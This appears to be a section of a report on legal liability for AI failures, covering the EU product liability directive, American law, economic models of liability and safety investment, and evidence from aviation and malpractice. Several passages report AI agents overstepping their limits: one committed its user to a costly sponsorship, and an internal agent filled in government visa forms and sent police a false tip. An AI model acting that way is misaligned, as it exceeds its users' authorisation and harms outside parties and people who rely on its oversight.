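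When the victims are a company's own customers, the market may make the company bear the cost of its failures even without liability. If diners know how likely each restaurant is to poison them, a careless one loses business. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for it, so without liability no restaurant spends more. Most buyers of AI systems are probably closer to the second case, because they can't easily tell which company's model makes fewer mistakes.

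Strict liability has its own weakness when victims can also prevent accidents. Courts can refuse compensation to careless victims, but a careful pedestrian who is sure of compensation still has no reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no rule based only on how careful each side was can give both sides the right incentives.

Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive, and many people with small losses don't sue. In one of the survey's examples, each victim loses $100 and suing costs $200. A $1 precaution would prevent 99% of accidents, but the company doesn't take it because nobody sues.

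Courts usually hold a company liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a hacker used one of three companies' models to do $900,000 of damage, and nobody can tell which. There is a one-third chance that it was any given company's model, so none of them pays. Under proportional liability, which some courts have used, each would pay $300,000. In the gain-per-failure formula, this raises d, the chance that a failure costs the company anything, from zero to one-third.

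### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than in the original text. It expressly covers software, including software used over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

Only people can claim compensation, not companies, although an insurer that has paid a victim can sue in the victim's place. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and the loss of data that the victim didn't use for work. It also covers damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for work. Victims can claim for financial loss only if it results from one of these kinds of damage.

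| Failure | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| An airline's chatbot misstates a refund rule and a traveller overpays | No, the only loss is money |
| A faulty checkout page costs an online shop $500 | No, the victim is a business and the only loss is money |
| An agent deletes someone's family photos and there is no backup | Yes, for the cost of recovering them |
| An agent deletes a company's customer records | No, the data were for work |
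| A medical program's mistake injures a patient | Yes, if the program was defective |

Most of the AI failures described in earlier sections therefore fall outside the directive, though victims can still sue under contract or negligence law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses them money.

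Even when the harm is covered, the maker is liable only if the product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. If a program misses one tumour in 200 and doctors miss more, a court might decide that the program is as safe as anyone could expect. Patients whose tumours it missed would then get nothing from its maker, and the program's price would not include their losses. In Shavell's terms, this result is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

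The directive changes who can be sued. A company that puts its name on someone else's AI system counts as the manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component, such as the underlying model, is liable too. The victim can claim the whole amount from either. Neither can limit this liability by contract, so the "as is" clauses in vendors' standard terms would not protect them against an injured patient. Those clauses may still affect how the companies later split the compensation between them, which depends on national law. A manufacturer can also agree in advance not to recover anything from a small software supplier, which gives that supplier less reason to be careful.

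Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctions. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. According to the preamble (Council of the European Union, 2024), people suing over an AI system don't have to explain how it works.

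Mello thought opacity might protect medical software from American lawsuits. In Europe, it could make a company easier to sue.

Under the European Union's product liability directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. AI companies can hardly use this defence for invented answers, which are a well-known problem. According to the directive's preamble, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains responsible for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings don't make a defective product safe, and a company can be liable for failing to supply a safety update. The preamble also explains that free open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

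A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in ordinary negligence claims over AI, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the parliament were split in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

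### The American position

In the United States, negligence is the usual rule, and it is unclear whether AI systems count as products. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, ties product liability to "tangible personal property". Families have nevertheless brought product liability claims against Character Technologies over harm to children who used its companion chatbots, and one suit also named Google. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would classify AI systems as products.

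A California law, AB 316, prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability just by arguing that the system acted on its own, according to Yao (2026) in *Acting with AI*. Air Canada had made a similar argument in the Moffatt case. Under AB 316, the victim still has to prove carelessness or a defect.

Yao describes a case in which that could be difficult. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship, and Heyneman eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao suggests that courts read the interaction log to find where the agent departed from its assigned task, and that developers should have a duty to build in checks and keep logs. This is a negligence standard, and it suits the Davos case because asking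 Heyneman to confirm would have taken almost no effort.

Product liability works less well for harm that careful developers can't yet prevent. American courts already impose strict liability on some activities, such as the use of explosives, but only if they are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts are wrong to require the activity to be uncommon, because a dangerous activity does more harm when it is common. Under the current rule, a company whose AI agents do millions of jobs a day could escape strict liability because its agents are so widely used. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts treat the development of the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous and award punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

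Strict liability gained support in autumn 2026, after several companies' AI agents acted on outside systems without permission. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) compares it to the rule for pet tigers, whose owners must pay for any injury the animal causes, whatever precautions they took. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

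Stricter liability might not work, partly because some companies couldn't pay. Kahn reported that Character.ai had filed for bankruptcy, and a stronger claim on such a company is worth little to victims. For this reason, supporters often want compulsory insurance as well.

Strict liability could discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download, strip of safeguards and run privately. The developer can't monitor each use or charge for it, so it can't recover the cost of harm through the price. Suppose releasing a model earns its developer $5 million in new business, is worth $500 million to users and leads to $50 million of harm. A strictly liable developer would lose $45 million by releasing the model, so it would keep it private, even though release would do far more good than harm. If the harm were $600 million, keeping the model private would be right, but a negligence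 rule might not lead the developer to do so. The choice between the two rules therefore depends heavily on how harmful an open model is, which is hard to know before its release.

Strict liability could push model makers into their customers' markets, because a company that supplies only the model receives only part of what the buyer pays. In the earlier airline example, the model maker received $12,000 of the $60,000 that the airline paid for its chatbot. If strict liability cost the model maker $9,000 a year for each chatbot, that would take three-quarters of this revenue. If it sold the whole chatbot itself, the same liability would take 15%, and it could supervise how the airline used the model. It could instead charge all its customers more for access, but that might drive away the low-risk ones.

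### An order to disclose and repair

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in visa applications on the State Department's website and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Little harm resulted, because the applications were incomplete and the police system marked the tip as spam. But the agencies learned of the incidents months later, and Kahn reports that Anthropic seems to have discovered them only when it searched old logs. The White House then ordered Anthropic and other leading AI companies to disclose all known "rogue AI" incidents immediately and to help the affected organisations repair any damage. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to a mandate for AI companies.

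As Kahn describes it, the order requires the company to help with repairs but not to pay compensation. The company pays for its own engineers' time, and the affected organisation bears the remaining costs unless it sues or agrees a settlement. If that organisation is a police department or federal agency, taxpayers bear those costs. As with free repair in the checkout example, AI companies may bear only a small share of the loss.

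Disclosure may matter more than the repairs, because an organisation can't claim for damage it doesn't know about. But a duty to disclose known incidents gives a company a reason not to look for them. The European directive deals with part of this problem by having courts presume that a product was defective if it didn't keep logs the law required.

The directive would probably not have helped with these incidents, though. A manufacturer isn't liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service, and Anthropic's agent was internal. According to Jahangir, European lawmakers who want new rules are also debating who should pay for harm AI systems cause during testing.

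### Passing the cost on

If the law makes an AI developer pay for its model's failures, the developer may raise its prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to study when this happens. The game has one language model provider and several competing firms that build products on its model, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Accidents cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation. The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safe, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training, then compete for customers.

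Safety training has diminishing returns. A firm's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b ÷ N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

Here a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, and b is how much accidents cost when training is poor. N is the total safety training behind the firm's product, combining the k examples the firm collects with the n the provider collects. The provider's examples are less relevant to any one firm, so ρ is below 1, but they benefit every firm. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth 100 of a firm's own. With 200 firms, they replace 20,000 examples that the firms would otherwise have to collect.

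Tsoy finds that the provider may still do too little, because in negotiations it captures only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. Suppose the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, examples cost the same for both, and the provider charges a subscription. With 200 firms and ρ at 0.5, the formulas imply that the provider earns most by collecting 2,500 examples, while the industry as a whole would earn most if the provider collected 10,000. If each firm wants the equivalent of 400, it makes up the difference itself, so products are equally safe either way but the industry pays more. The provider invests even less if it charges per token. The firms, however, tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer product helps each of them take customers from the others.

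In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents too. The result depends on whether the law adds liability or only moves it from the firm to the provider. In an example of the second case, accidents cost 10 cents per conversation, and the law shifts 6 cents of that to the provider.

| Per conversation | Firm bears it all | Provider bears 6 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Access fee | 20 cents | 26 cents |
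| Firm's accident cost | 10 cents | 4 cents |
| Firm's total | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Provider's accident cost | 0 cents | 6 cents |
| Provider keeps | 20 cents | 20 cents |

The firm is still willing to pay 30 cents in total, so the provider recovers the full 6 cents in the fee. In the model, neither side changes how much it spends on safety.

Added liability, by contrast, makes someone in the industry pay for harm that outsiders used to bear. If β is 0.5 and the firms do their own safety training, doubling b raises total safety training by about 59% and cuts accidents by about 21%. If much of the new cost is unavoidable, the effect is smaller and total investment can fall, because unavoidable costs lower profits without rewarding safety. Many AI failures today cost the companies little. For example, a traveller who receives a wrong answer rarely claims compensation. A law that made the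 companies pay would therefore mostly add liability.

Liability can still reduce harm when providers pass its cost on to customers. In Shavell's analysis, the price should rise, because customers then buy less of a product that harms other people. Providers also still gain by preventing accidents, since one that cuts its accident cost from 6 cents to 3 while its rivals don't can match their price and keep the extra 3 cents.

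Tsoy's result on shifting liability depends on each firm negotiating with the provider over the fee and, in the extension, over the firm's own safety training. A small business that accepts standard terms online negotiates neither, and it may not know how safe the model is. Making the provider liable could then improve safety even if total liability stayed the same, because the provider's incentive to make the model safer would no longer depend on customers noticing and paying for the improvement. Tsoy's results are theoretical and concern ordinary errors rather than catastrophes.

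### What happened when liability changed

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 let researchers measure the effect of removing liability, because it protected the makers of small aircraft from most lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that planes became less likely to have an accident after passing that age. Owners and pilots also behaved more carefully in other measurable ways. The likely explanation is moral hazard, as in Cooper and Ross's model of warranties.

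This is good evidence that liability can make users careless, but weaker evidence about manufacturers. The maker of an 18-year-old plane settled its design long ago, so ending the right to sue mainly affected the owner. An AI vendor can change its product every week, and liability gives it a reason to. The finding applies best to customers who control how an AI system works, such as a developer directing a coding agent, and hardly at all to outsiders, who can do little to protect themselves from someone else's agent.

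Studies of medical malpractice mostly find that liability has little effect on safety. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) studied older Americans with serious heart disease. In states that directly limited malpractice liability, hospital spending fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared patients in the American military health system who could sue with active-duty patients who could not. Doctors spent about 5% less on hospital care when the patient couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to patients. Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020 and found that most showed no link between the threat of lawsuits and the quality of care.

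By contrast, Zabinski and Black found in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) that after five states capped damages between 2003 and 2005, rates of preventable complications in their hospitals gradually rose by about 16% compared with other states. These rates come from the same kind of billing records as PSI 90, so they have some of the same weaknesses. But they track the errors that lawsuits are supposed to prevent, whereas deaths have many other causes.

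Malpractice law may be weak partly because so few victims use it. Researchers who reviewed hospital records from New York in 1984 found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. If 2% of injuries led to payment, a $100,000 injury would cost the hospital or its insurer $2,000 on average. Many doctors also have insurance whose price depends little on their own record. Neither problem has to carry over to AI. Agents can keep complete logs, strict liability means victims don't have to prove carelessness, and insurers can base premiums on tests. But if victims never learn that an AI system harmed them, as nearly happened to the agencies in the October incidents, AI companies could pay for as few of their failures as hospitals do.

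The European directive's effect on injuries will probably be hard to measure. Researchers could compare injuries from AI systems placed on the market before and after its start date, but an older system counts as a new product under the directive once an update substantially changes it. Within a year or two, few systems may remain under the old rules.
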